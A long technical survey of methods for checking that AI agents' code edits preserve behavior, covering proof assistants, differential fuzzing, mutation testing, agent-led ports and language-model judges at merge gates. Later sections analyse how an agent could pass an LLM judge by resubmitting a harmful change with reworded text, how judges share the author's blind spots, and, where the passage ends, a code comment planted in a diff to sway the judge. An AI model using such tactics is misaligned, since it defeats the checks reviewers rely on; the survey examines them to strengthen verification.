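A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq can express arguments that a solver can't find on its own, including proofs that hold for any number of loop iterations. People used to write these proofs by hand, often writing ten times as much proof as program code. Language models can now do much of this work, and their unreliability doesn't matter because the proof assistant's kernel, a small program that checks every step, rejects invalid proofs.

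Zeng and colleagues asked models to write a program and its specification in Dafny so that a verifier could prove that each implied the other. The best model they tried, Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, solved none of their 2,389 problems with four attempts at each. This task is harder than comparing two existing versions, because the model also has to write the program and the specification.

*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* presents Trivet, in which GPT-5.5 writes Lean proofs about changes to LLVM code. An ordinary program generates the theorem and the routine parts of the proof, and the model fills in the rest. At the same time, the model looks for a counterexample, which Lean also checks. Trivet proved all 74 valid changes in the test set and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Generating the routine parts this way reduced the average cost by 88% compared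 with asking the model for the whole proof.

The researchers compared Trivet with Alive2 on 30 valid, loop-free changes to code that uses fixed-size numbers. Trivet proved all 30, while Alive2 proved 20 and timed out after two hours on each of the others. One of those ten was the claim that dividing `x` by `y`, dropping the fraction and multiplying by `y` again never gives more than `x`. Trivet proved it for 32-bit numbers in under six minutes. Alive2's failure rate here isn't typical, because the researchers chose 15 of the changes for being ones it couldn't prove within ten seconds. On the other 15, Alive2 took less than a second each and Trivet took a median of almost eight minutes. It makes sense to try a solver first and use an agent only when the solver fails to find a proof.

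Trivet can also prove that a change preserves behavior for numbers of every size, and it handles simple loops without a bound on the number of iterations. In one example, the old code counts how many times it can subtract `b` from `n / a`, and the new code computes `n / (a * b)` directly. The model has to find a loop invariant. In this example, the invariant is that the number of subtractions done plus the number remaining equals the new code's result.

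R2C2, the system in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation*, checks complete functions. Its developers had GPT-6 Sol translate the 519 C programs that VERT had also checked, then had an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol write Rocq proofs that the Rust versions refine the originals. The agent proved 486 translations correct for any number of loop iterations. R2C2 failed on 7 and reported counterexamples for the other 26. Only 3 of those counterexamples were real errors, and the other 23 were false alarms caused by undefined behavior in the C source.

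One of the real errors would be very hard to find by testing. The C program stores the length of a text in a 32-bit number, so it treats a text of 4,294,967,299 characters as having only 3 and processes just those. The Rust version goes through the whole text and crashes.

Validating programs that averaged only 13 lines took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average, with a median cost of $1.09. The most expensive case, which contained three nested loops, took over five and a half hours and cost $44.31. For a 312-line image library, the agent needed 12.6 hours for the function that reads files and 7 hours for the one that writes them.

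When the same agent writes both the edit and the proof, the kernel isn't enough on its own. It confirms that a proof establishes a theorem, but not that the theorem describes the edit. Trivet accepts a proof only under these conditions:

- The kernel accepts the complete proof.
- The proof contains no placeholders such as Lean's `sorry`, which stands in for a missing step.
- It relies only on Lean's standard axioms.
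- The two programs and the theorem are the ones that Trivet generated.

R2C2 has similar rules and lets the proof agent change only its own proof files. However, a model also matches the C arguments to the Rust arguments, and this matching becomes part of the theorem. The researchers chose the permitted inputs for each program by hand. A team using such a system on its own code would have to review both the matching and the permitted inputs.

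### Checking a model's explanation

Writing a full proof requires a formal model of the language. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, presented at a workshop in June 2026, describes a less demanding method. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro reads two pieces of code and explains whether they are equivalent. The model then rewrites the relevant code as a list of simple facts, such as "the value of `a` on line 1 reaches line 3" or "line 6 runs only if `c` is true". The logic engine Soufflé uses these facts to determine whether the final values must match.

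The researchers tested this on 20 pairs. The agent was wrong about 8, and the logic engine caught 6 of those errors, all cases where the agent had called two different programs equivalent. In one pair, the old loop read a character before checking that its position was inside the text, while the new loop checked first. The agent overlooked that the old order could read invalid memory, but the facts showed that different conditions controlled the steps.

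The engine also rejected 3 correct answers. In one case, a chain of `if` statements replaced an equivalent `switch` statement, and the engine couldn't match the two using its vocabulary of facts. In the 2 errors it missed, both the agent and the engine classified equivalent programs as different.

As a merge gate, the engine would have accepted none of the 12 pairs that differed, while the agent alone would have accepted 6 of them. But the engine would have accepted only 3 of the 8 equivalent pairs. The sample is small, and the researchers chose 15 of the pairs because their facts could describe them.

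A more basic weakness, which *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* acknowledges, is that nothing checks the facts against the code. If the model leaves out a line that writes to a file, or records that both versions call the same function when they don't, the engine can reason validly from false premises. A compiler could extract the facts instead, but the researchers leave that to future work. Until then, the method only checks that the model's reasoning is consistent and doesn't prove anything about the program.

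### What cheap proofs don't provide

Writing the proof for a typical short function costs about a dollar, so it is no longer the main obstacle. But the proof is about a mathematical model of the program, and someone still has to build that model and make sure it matches the real language.

Even widely used languages have gaps in their definitions. Lopes and colleagues found at least five possible meanings for one LLVM instruction when its input is undefined, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. They had to get LLVM's developers to agree on one meaning before they could say which optimizations were wrong. Python has no official formal semantics, and its `+` can run code that a programmer has written for a new type, so a proof about `total` would have to specify which kinds of prices it covers. Trivet doesn't yet support memory or floating-point numbers.

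R2C2 needs a description of every library function that it doesn't analyze. Its developers supplied 25 for C and 49 for Rust, and an error in any of them could invalidate a proof. The verdict can also depend on the descriptions. Two of the three real errors that R2C2 found were in translations that crash when the computer runs out of memory, whereas the C originals receive an error value. Both translations would pass under a description in which memory never runs out.

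**Input and output.** R2C2 records each file operation as an event and requires both versions to produce the same events. If the old program reads a file in several small pieces and the new one reads it all at once, the proof fails even if the results are identical. Its model also leaves out buffering, C's temporary storage of file data.

**Concurrency.** Most of these tools assume that nothing else changes the data while a function runs. Suppose `a` and `b` in the midpoint example are shared variables, with `b` equal to 10, and another thread changes `a` from 0 to 10 during the calculation. The old version reads `a` once, so it returns 5 or 10. The new version reads `a` twice. If the change comes between the two reads, it computes 0 + (10 - 10) / 2 and returns 0, which the old version could never return. The edit would still pass an equivalence check that assumes a single thread.

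## Running both versions on the same inputs

Running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the results is simpler than proving the versions equivalent. A proof needs a mathematical model of the program, which most of the code that agents edit lacks. The comparison works in any language and with any library. A difference on a valid input disproves equivalence, but matching results show only that the versions agree on the inputs tried.

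Such a check needs inputs and a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether an observed result is right. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* records the two separately for each method it surveys, since a model can propose an input while a reference program supplies the answer. Three common checks differ in these respects:

| Check | Source of the inputs | Source of the expected results |
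|---|---|---|
| Existing test suite | Developers | Developers, when they wrote the tests |
| Tests generated from the old version | A tool or a language model | Recorded results of the old version |
| Differential fuzzing | A random generator, often thousands of inputs | The old version, running next to the new one |

An existing test suite can show that an edit broke behavior that a developer thought to test. Generated tests and fuzzing can expose differences that nobody anticipated, but with these methods the old version's output counts as correct, even where it has bugs. That is the right standard for checking that behavior is unchanged, because a refactoring isn't supposed to fix bugs.

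Existing test suites can also reject harmless edits. If an agent renames an internal function and updates every caller in the program, a test that still uses the old name will fail. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a benchmark of large refactorings, criticizes earlier benchmarks for using tests that require particular implementation details and so reject correct solutions.

### How much 2,000 matching results establish

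Random inputs allow a statistical statement that hand-picked tests don't. Suppose an edit changes the result on a share p of the inputs that a generator produces. One random input then shows no difference with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all show none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the largest share that a clean run leaves plausible:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

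If both versions behave the same on n random inputs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that they differ on at most about 3/n of all inputs. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The bound is 0.3% after 1,000 inputs without a difference and 0.15% after 2,000. A bound of one in a million takes three million inputs.

The same formula gives the chance that 2,000 inputs miss a difference altogether:

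| Share of inputs on which the versions differ | Chance that 2,000 inputs all agree |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% |

The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way the test drew them, so it doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker. If the generator makes lists of whole numbers, the version of `total` that uses `sum` will pass any number of runs, but those runs don't test decimal prices. In the midpoint example, a generator that picks positions in short arrays will never cause an overflow.

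Most modern fuzzers also break the assumption of independence. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach something new, and makes small changes to them to make new ones. This usually finds more differences than blind sampling, but 3/n is then only a rough guide.

### Refactorings that pass their tests

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) report the largest measurement of what test suites miss. They took 364 small Python programs from three benchmarks and asked six models to make each one faster and, separately, to simplify it. They prompted the models to return the code unchanged if they couldn't edit it safely.

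This produced 4,368 refactorings. The researchers dropped 830 that timed out or didn't compile, then ran the other 3,538 and their originals on the same inputs, using 2,000 for each function and 1,000 for each complete program. They counted a refactoring as non-equivalent if even one output differed.

By that standard, 933 refactorings (26%) changed behavior. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Simplifying code was no safer than speeding it up, since the rate was about 26% for both. Of the 933, 202 passed all of the benchmark's own tests:

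| Benchmark | Tests per program | Refactorings analyzed | Not equivalent | Not equivalent, but passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 (22%) |
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 (21%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 (22%) |

APPS has seven times as many tests per program as MBPP, but its tests missed the same share of errors. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of these tests follow the same paths through the code. APPS programs are also more complex, so they need more tests.

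Someone who sees a passing test run needs to know how often passing refactorings change behavior. That rate was about 7% (202 of 2,807), if the 2,605 refactorings with no detected difference also passed their tests.

None of these rates describes a current coding agent. The models date from 2023 to 2025, each gave a single answer without running anything, and the programs were short exercises. Newer models should make fewer mistakes on such exercises. But an agent that runs the tests will fix the mistakes they catch, so most of the remaining mistakes will be ones the tests miss.

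Fuzzing needs a generator for each program, because random data is rarely valid input. A binary search, for instance, needs a sorted list, and the target should sometimes be in the list and sometimes not. The 2026 study relied on input rules that people had checked by hand. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) has a language model write the generator instead. The tool tries each generator on 100 random byte sequences and returns any failures to the model, which gets three attempts in all. The tool then fuzzes both versions until it has tried 1,000 distinct inputs or a minute has passed.

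On 500 pairs of Python and Java programs, DIFUZZI found a difference in every non-equivalent pair where one program was a copy of the other with a single planted edit. It found a difference in 92% of the non-equivalent pairs where the second program was a separately written solution. The benchmarks' tests determined which pairs counted as non-equivalent, so DIFUZZI's score doesn't drop when it misses a difference that those tests also miss.

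DIFUZZI compares only return values for functions and printed output for complete programs. If both versions fail on an input, it counts that as agreement, even if the errors differ. It also rejects a generator if the old program fails on any of the 100 trial inputs. A generator for `total` would therefore avoid `None`, the one input that exposes the shortcut for empty orders.

### Reaching the changed code

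A test can't detect a change in code that it never runs. Scrapy, a Python tool for collecting web pages, once received a commit with the message "Simplify retry_times assignment statement". The new line was:

```python
retry_times = request.meta.get('max_retry_times') or self.max_retry_times
```

The old code used a request's own retry limit if it had one. Python treats 0 as false, so the new line ignored a limit of 0 and used the general limit instead. Scrapy could then retry requests that it should have tried only once. The developers noticed the mistake several days later.

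Gröninger, Souza and Pradel (2025), in *ChangeGuard*, use this commit to introduce a tool that runs a changed function on its own, without the rest of the project:

1. It puts the old and new versions of the function into one program and removes their parameters.
2. It runs both. When the code reads a missing value or calls a missing function, a small neural network predicts what type of value fits, such as a whole number or a list. The tool then picks a value of that type, sometimes one that appears in the function's own code, and gives each version a separate copy.
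3. It compares return values and arguments, printed output, calls to outside functions, and exceptions that the code raises on purpose.
4. It repeats this with other values until it finds a difference or has done 300 runs.

The researchers labelled 224 changes from ten Python projects by hand and compared the tool with the projects' own tests:

| | ChangeGuard | Existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detected, of 131 behavior-changing edits (recall) | 91 (69.5%) | 10 (7.6%) |
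| Wrongly passed | 12 | 29 |
| No verdict | 28 | 92 |
| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 77.1% | 83.3% |

The 7.6% figure understates how well the tests did, because they gave no result for 92 of the 131 edits, for example when the project failed to build. Where they did run, they caught 10 of 39, still only about a quarter.

ChangeGuard also raised 27 false alarms, 21 of them on edits that moved, removed or changed a call to an outside function. The tool invents the results of such calls, so it can't determine whether a difference in them matters. It described 60 changes as "likely semantics-preserving", and 12 of those changed behavior. Reaching that verdict takes about five minutes because it requires all 300 runs, at roughly a second each.

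Renaming creates another obstacle, because a test that calls a method by its old name won't compile against the new version. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) presents a Java tool that avoids this by testing through callers that are identical in both versions. The tool first looks for unchanged classes that call the changed code. Libraries often have none, because their callers are in other people's programs. In that case, a language model writes a new class that uses only public methods and compiles against both versions.

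One commit in the study renamed a private method from `defensiveCopy` to `clone`. The method copies an array so that outside code can't alter the original. The generated class passes an array to the library, changes the array, and then reads the stored contents back through a public method. It never mentions either private name, but it would still reveal a missing copy. The model then writes tests for this class, and SemaDiff runs them on both versions. Any difference in the test results counts as a change in behavior.

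The researchers tested SemaDiff on 183 commits from seven Java projects, each containing at least one refactoring. It classified about 76% of them correctly. Every commit it flagged had changed behavior (100% precision), but its recall was only 59%, so as a merge gate it would have let through about four in ten behavior-changing commits.

Some of the misses may be due to strict labels, under which any added functionality was a change in behavior, even making a private method public. A test that has to compile against the old version can't call a method that was private there, so it can't detect that change.

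Tests that used the generated classes exposed 98% of the changes that SemaDiff found, while tests that used the project's existing callers exposed about 15%.

A coverage report lists the lines that the tests ran, so a reviewer can see which changed lines no test reached. But a test can run a line without catching an error in it. For example, the single test `total([2, 3], 1) == 4` runs every line of `total` and still misses most of the errors described at the start.

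### Repairing code until the tests pass

Agents usually run the tests while they work and keep editing until the tests pass. *RefactorAssist* (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2026) measured the effect of this on 10,000 pairs of a Java method and its tests, taken from ten projects. An older open model, StarCoder2, refactored the code, and 31.6% of the results failed to compile or failed a test. An ordinary program then restored missing imports and brackets and fixed simple type errors, which reduced the failures to 19.7%. For the rest, GPT-4o explained what had gone wrong and StarCoder2 tried again. After ten rounds, 6.6% still failed, or 5.8% in the best setup.

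The repairs were guided and evaluated with the same tests, so 6.6% is the rate of failed tests, not the rate of changed behavior. In a sample of 300 of the original failures, 13.7% came from added functionality and 9% from unhandled edge cases. A repair loop removes such errors only where a test exposes them. A team that uses such a loop should do the final check with tests kept out of the loop, or with a fuzzer.

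The easiest way for an agent to pass every test of preserved behavior is to undo its refactoring, which leaves the program unchanged. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines tests with structural checks. The benchmark has 100 large refactorings from real projects, and for each one the original developers edited 92 files on average. Each task has about 81 rules describing code patterns that should appear or disappear. In one task, calls to a general helper function should be replaced with calls to more specific ones.

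If the tests pass, an agent's score is the share of rules it satisfies. If they fail, it scores zero, even if it made every requested change. An agent that changes nothing also scores zero because, by construction, the original code satisfies none of the rules.

GPT-5.2 passed the tests on 76% of tasks when it had detailed instructions, and its average score was 69.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 67% of the rules but passed the tests on only 43% of tasks, for a score of 32.1%. GPT-5.2 ran the tests less often than Sonnet 4.5. In the cases the researchers examined, it made individual, targeted edits, while Sonnet 4.5 ran search-and-replace commands across the whole project.

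### Three ports by agents

A port rewrites a program in another programming language. None of the old text survives, so comparing source code is useless, and the evidence has to come from what the program does or produces. In 2026, developers used agents for several large ports and checked them with very different oracles, which are methods for deciding whether a program's behavior is correct.

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes porting Bun's 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at API prices. Sumner founded Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

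Bun's test suite was written in TypeScript, so it could run against either version. It contained about 60,000 tests with over a million checks. The Rust version passed the whole suite on six platforms before it was merged. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and that he confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

Eight weeks after the merge, the team knew of 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but worked differently:

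- In Zig, the program always evaluates the expression inside an `assert`. Rust's `debug_assert!` disappears from release builds, along with everything inside it. One such expression also registered a file for automatic reloading, so reloading broke in some projects, but only in release builds.
- The Zig code ignored a stray last byte in UTF-16 text, which normally uses two or four bytes per character. The Rust code crashed on it.
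- An agent had left a placeholder value of 64 where the old code used up to 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that.
- A change in the order of two text-processing steps made Bun print the package name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`.

Differential fuzzing would probably have caught the UTF-16 crash quickly, since about half of randomly chosen lengths are odd. It would have been very unlikely to catch the file-name limit, which takes hundreds of thousands of names to reach. After the merge, the team began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers continuously. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 fixes.

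One test failed because the new version was better. The test required Bun to report an error for a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting, which had exhausted the old parser's call stack. The Rust parser used less stack space and could read the file.

**Ladybird** is a new web browser. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes using Claude Code and Codex to port part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. This part parses a script and translates it into bytecode, the instructions the engine runs. The port was about 25,000 lines long and took two weeks.

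Kling required both versions to produce byte-for-byte identical syntax trees and bytecode. The port caused no regressions in the 52,898 tests of test262, the standard JavaScript test suite, or in Ladybird's own 12,461 tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running in lockstep, and the browser compared their output for every script on the pages he visited.

Ladybird's comparison checks far more per input than Bun's tests, which check only the few values their authors chose. It would reveal a single wrong instruction even if the script still printed the right answer. The lockstep runs also include scripts from real use, which test suites rarely do. But, as with the Go compiler comparison, a match shows agreement only on the scripts that went through both versions.

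It also restricts the new code. The Rust version has to imitate details such as how the C++ version assigns registers, and Kling concedes that much of it could be simpler. The team can't simplify it until they are ready to retire the C++ version or accept a weaker oracle.

Mike Krieger ported an internal tool at Anthropic from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend, according to Anthropic (2026). The tool had no test suite that could run against both versions, so Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on each and compared the output of every command. Agents fixed each difference until all seven scenarios matched. Claude then designed a larger suite and ran it on four successive nights, fixing what broke. These runs found small faults that the seven scenarios had missed.

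| Port | Inputs | What the check compared |
|---|---|---|
| Bun | About 60,000 tests on each platform | Values that the tests' authors chose |
| Ladybird | 65,359 tests and the pages Kling visited | Complete syntax trees and bytecode |
| Anthropic's tool | Seven scenarios | Complete output of each command |

Ladybird's zero regressions and Bun's 19 don't show which method is safer. Kling was reporting results from before Ladybird's port was widely used, and that port was a small fraction of the size of Bun's. The output of a parser and bytecode generator is also easy to compare, since they take in text and produce data. Bun handles files, network connections and other programs, and many of its effects occur outside the program.

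### Results that vary between runs

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because it depends on timing or a network connection. Even if each test in a suite of 10,000 fails by chance only once in 10,000 runs, about 63% of full runs will contain at least one false alarm.

Rerunning failed tests until they pass, as many teams do, hides real errors that an agent has introduced, such as two threads that interfere with each other in one run out of twenty. It is safer to also measure how often the old version fails. Thillen and colleagues run the tests five times on the original code and five times on the human developers' refactoring. An agent's version passes if it does no worse than the worst of those ten runs.

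The rule compares only the numbers of passing and failing tests, so a newly broken test can go unnoticed if a flaky one happens to pass. Comparing tests by name would prevent that. Five runs are also very few, since by the exact formula above, a test that passes all five could still fail up to 45% of the time.

In differential fuzzing, running the old version twice on the same inputs shows which results vary even without an edit, such as dates, random identifiers or the order of items in a set. The tester can then fix the clock and the random seed, or leave those results out of the comparison. As with the kernel's `objdiff`, leaving results out can hide a real change. ChangeGuard assumes that the code gives the same results every time.

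### Effects that nobody can replay

Running two versions on the same input is harder when the first run changes data that the second run uses. If the old `total` emptied the caller's list, the new one would receive an empty list and appear to be wrong. ChangeGuard solves this by giving each version its own copy of every value. For files and databases, a test system can restore a saved copy before each run.

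Giving each version its own copy of the data doesn't help if the program sends an email or charges a credit card. A tester can put a recorder between the program and the outside service, save the replies that the old version receives, and play them back to the new version. This works as long as both versions send the same requests. If the new version combines two requests into one, the recording has no reply for the combined request, and the check can't continue even if the change is harmless.

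Another option is to compare the requests without carrying them out, as ChangeGuard does for calls to outside functions. This comparison caused most of its false alarms. Ignoring requests can miss real changes. DIFUZZI doesn't yet observe files or global variables, so it would accept an edit that stops a function from saving its result. Parsing a script has no outside effects, so the Ladybird browser could run both versions on every script without this problem.

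### Testing the tests on broken code

Before relying on a test suite, a team can check whether it detects errors. Anthropic recommends running it on the original program, where it should pass, and then on deliberately broken code, where it should fail. Mutation testing automates the second step by making many copies of a program, each with one small error, and counting how many of those errors the tests detect.

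For `total` and the test `total([2, 3], 1) == 4`, three such copies might be:

| Planted change | Result of the test call | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| `s - discount` becomes `s + discount` | 6 | Yes |
| `s = s + p` becomes `s = p` | 2 | Yes |
| `discount=0` becomes `discount=1` | 4 | No |

The last error survives because the test always supplies a discount. Adding `total([2, 3]) == 5` would catch it. Some planted changes, such as writing `p + s` for `s + p`, don't affect the result for numbers, so no test with numeric prices can catch them. Deciding which surviving changes are harmless is the equivalence problem again, so someone has to review them.

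Planted errors are most useful in the code that the agent's edit changes. If the tests still pass when a line there is broken, their result on the agent's version of that line means little. The team should run this trial with the test suite as it was before the agent started, since the agent may have changed the tests too.

Tests that score well on planted errors may still miss some of an agent's mistakes. DIFUZZI caught every harmful single edit but missed 8% of the separately written non-equivalent programs. An agent's refactoring often resembles those programs more than it resembles a one-character error.

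## Asking a language model whether behavior changed

A project's own tests can't run if the project won't build, which happened with some of the edits in the ChangeGuard study. A language model can still judge whether the behavior changed, given both versions of the code or just the diff. It doesn't need an input generator or formal semantics either, and it can read any common programming language. It can also consider the intent of the edit. If the request states that orders always arrive as lists, the model can ignore what `total` does with `None`.

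A script can ask a language model whether an edit changed behavior and block the merge if the answer is "changed", so this check is automatic. But it isn't sound, because no rule guarantees that the model's generated verdict matches what the program does. A tree comparison, by contrast, accepts edits according to a rule whose assumptions can be listed. Researchers can only measure how often a model's verdicts are right, using examples whose answers they know from another source.

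### Predicting test results without running the tests

At Meta, Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, gave an agent two patches for the same bug and asked whether both would get the same results from the project's tests. The agent could search and read the whole repository but couldn't run the project's code. A template in the prompt required it to write down:

- what each patch changes and what the tests check
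- for each relevant test, whether it passes or fails with each patch, with a trace through the code as evidence
- a test whose result differs, or an argument that none exists
- a conclusion that follows from these claims

In one pair of patches to the web framework Django, both were meant to print a year as two digits, and one called `format(self.data.year, "04d")`. Without the template, the agent assumed `format` was Python's built-in function and declared the patches equivalent. With the template, the agent looked up the definition and found that the file has its own `format`, which takes a date and crashes on a number. The template is only a prompt, and no logic engine checks the reasoning the agent fills in.

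The researchers first tried 170 pairs that they had selected to be difficult, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% and took 2.8 times as many steps. The published percentages correspond to 70 pairs with different test results and 100 with the same results, which gives these error counts:

| Error | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Different pair accepted as equivalent (of 70) | 15 | 12 |
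| Equivalent pair rejected as different (of 100) | 22 | 7 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false rejects. The judge still accepted 17% of the pairs that behaved differently, which is the error that matters most at a merge gate.

The task in the second experiment was to judge whether each of 200 patches from another agent, half of them correct, was equivalent to the developers' own fix. Opus 4.5 was right in 93% of cases with the template and 87% without it. Asking a single question, with no access to the repository, gave the right answer in 86% of cases.

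In both experiments, the correct answers came from running the tests, so "equivalent" means only that the tests give the same results. If `total([2, 3], 1) == 4` were the only test for `total`, the shortcut for empty orders would count as equivalent, and a judge that rejected it because of `None` would be marked wrong. The template even limits the agent to edge cases that the existing tests exercise. The 93% therefore measures how well the model predicts test results, and a team with a working build can get those results by running the tests.

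### Judging Java refactorings

Gheyi and colleagues used a standard closer to unchanged behavior. They defined behavior by what client code can observe and also required the new version to compile. The dataset contains 226 bugs that users had reported in the refactoring commands of three Java editors, IntelliJ IDEA, Eclipse and NetBeans. In 185 of them the refactored program no longer compiles, and in the other 41 it compiles but behaves differently. The researchers confirmed the 185 with a compiler, and for each of the 41 they wrote a test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one.

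In a typical behavior change, a method `m` calls `super.k()`, the parent class's version of `k`. Eclipse moved `m` into a subclass, which has a different parent class, so the program printed 20 instead of 10. To get credit for spotting such a change, a model had to write its own test that ran on both versions and gave different results.

| Judge, first run | All bugs found (of 226) | Behavior changes found (of 41) |
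|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.5% | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 38 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 94.7% | 38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 40 |
| SafeRefactor, which generates tests | 97.8% | 41 |

The last column is more informative, since any compiler finds the other 185 bugs. GPT-5.4 missed some of those too. In all five runs, it accepted `(flag ? 1 : 2).byteValue()`, which doesn't compile because a Java `int` has no methods. The older tool SafeRefactor found every behavior change without a language model, but it needs Java 8 and failed on some programs with newer features.

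Every example in the dataset is faulty, so these scores don't measure how often a judge rejects correct refactorings. On a separate set of 50 correct refactorings, GPT-5.4 accepted 48 and GPT-OSS-20B accepted 43. Both of GPT-5.4's false alarms came with tests that used reflection to inspect a field, which the paper's definition of behavior excludes.

The results also depended on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. At temperature zero, GPT-5.4 found only 24 of the 41 behavior changes and classified 15 of the others as harmless. A team might well choose that setting to make its merge gate repeatable.

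The programs averaged 10.8 lines, and some of the bug reports had been public since 2005, so they may have been in the models' training data. On 44 refactorings from five real Java projects, GPT-5.4 was given only the diff and returned "unknown" for 18, often because the diff didn't show whether code elsewhere still used a name that had moved or changed. Missing context also leads models to approve incorrect code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), it accounted for 32% of such approvals, while overlooked bugs accounted for 37%.

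### How small edits upset the verdict

Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, tested language models as judges of edits designed either to preserve or to change a program's behavior. Their benchmark, CETBench, starts with pairs of Python solutions to programming-contest problems and applies one to five small edits. Each of the seven kinds of edit has a harmless and a harmful form. For example, the harmless form of one edit reverses an `if` condition and swaps the two branches, while the harmful form only reverses the condition. They used the problems' own tests to confirm which edits changed the results.

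The pairs that began as two copies of the same program most resemble an agent's refactoring. Before any edits, GPT-5.1 recognized all of them as equivalent. After the edits, it accepted 7% of the pairs whose behavior had changed and rejected 9.5% of the rest. GPT-4o accepted 19% of the changed pairs, and the small model Mistral-7B accepted nearly all of them. GPT-5.1 did much worse on separately written solutions to the same problem, recognizing only about half of the equivalent pairs even before the edits.

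Newer results on similar edits look better. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) applied up to five edits to short Python functions. The best of five models, Qwen3-235B, judged 99.7% of pairs correctly when instructed to reason step by step, and 86% to 88% without that instruction.

The researchers also asked the models to pick, from a list of nine, the kind of edit that had changed the behavior. Mistral-Small-24B got 94.7% of the equivalence verdicts right but named the correct edit in only 54.4% of cases. Oza and colleagues found a similar problem in the models' explanations. In many correct "not equivalent" verdicts, the model blamed a harmless difference between two algorithms and overlooked the planted error. A reviewer who relies on the explanation may therefore inspect the wrong line.

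Problem difficulty matters more than either benchmark suggests. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) compared contest programs that people had written independently. OpenAI's o4-mini wrongly judged 5.5% of the non-equivalent pairs equivalent for the easiest problems and 33.3% for the hardest. It was also more likely to make this mistake when the two programs had a similar structure, as the versions before and after a refactoring usually do. When the researchers asked about each of 900 pairs three times, the verdict varied for 18% of them.

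### What 93% accuracy means at a merge gate

Suppose that 20% of an agent's supposedly harmless changes alter behavior, and that the judge is right 93% of the time on both kinds of change. Out of 1,000 changes:

| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 200 that alter behavior | 14 | 186 |
| 800 that preserve it | 744 | 56 |

The gate accepts 758 changes, of which 14, or about 1.8%, still alter behavior. Without the gate, the share would be 20%. The gate also wrongly refuses 7% of the changes that preserve behavior, and these mistakes make up almost a quarter of all refusals.

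This is only an illustration, because the 20% is invented and Ugare and Chandra didn't split their 93% by kind of change. They did split the results for the difficult pairs, where the judge accepted 17% of the differing pairs and rejected 7% of the equivalent ones. At those rates, about 4.4% of accepted changes would alter behavior.

The result also depends on how often the agent's edits change behavior. If only 5% do, about 0.4% of the edits the 93% judge accepts will be behavior-changing. But 59% of the edits it refuses will be false alarms, and developers may start to ignore its refusals.

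The check is even less reliable if the agent can retry. If the judge accepts 7% of harmful changes and its errors are independent between attempts, an agent that keeps resubmitting a harmful change with slightly different wording has a 52% chance of getting it accepted within ten attempts (1 − 0.93¹⁰).

### When the judge resembles the author

The calculation assumes that the judge is as good at catching this agent's mistakes as it was on the benchmark. But an agent usually corrects the mistakes it notices, so the harmful changes that reach the gate are mostly ones it missed. A judge built on the same model may well miss them too. In the Django example, whoever wrote the faulty patch probably made the same assumption about `format` as the judge that approved it. If the judge misses half of the harmful changes for this reason, harmful changes make up about 12% of those the gate accepts.

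*Coding Triangle* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 was more inclined to judge its own solutions correct than those of another model. Using a different model as the judge helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. In grading tasks outside programming, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, and using more expensive models from the same vendors didn't remove the correlation.

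Sun and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash 81 code pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly got wrong. All three models failed on 24 of them. Some of those failures may be due to errors in the benchmark, because a manual review attributed 17 of the 81 cases to wrong benchmark answers.

If two judges made independent errors at the 7% rate, only 0.5% of harmful changes would get past both, but at least one judge would reject 13.5% of good changes. More harmful changes would get past both if the judges tended to make the same errors. Meta's 93% result comes from a Claude model judging patches by an agent that ran on Gemini, so it doesn't show how well a model judges its own work.

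### Text in the diff that sways the judge

A compiler ignores comments, but a language model reads them along with the code and its own instructions. An agent might add this to `total`:

```python
    # Callers always pass a list, so behavior is unchanged.
    if not prices:
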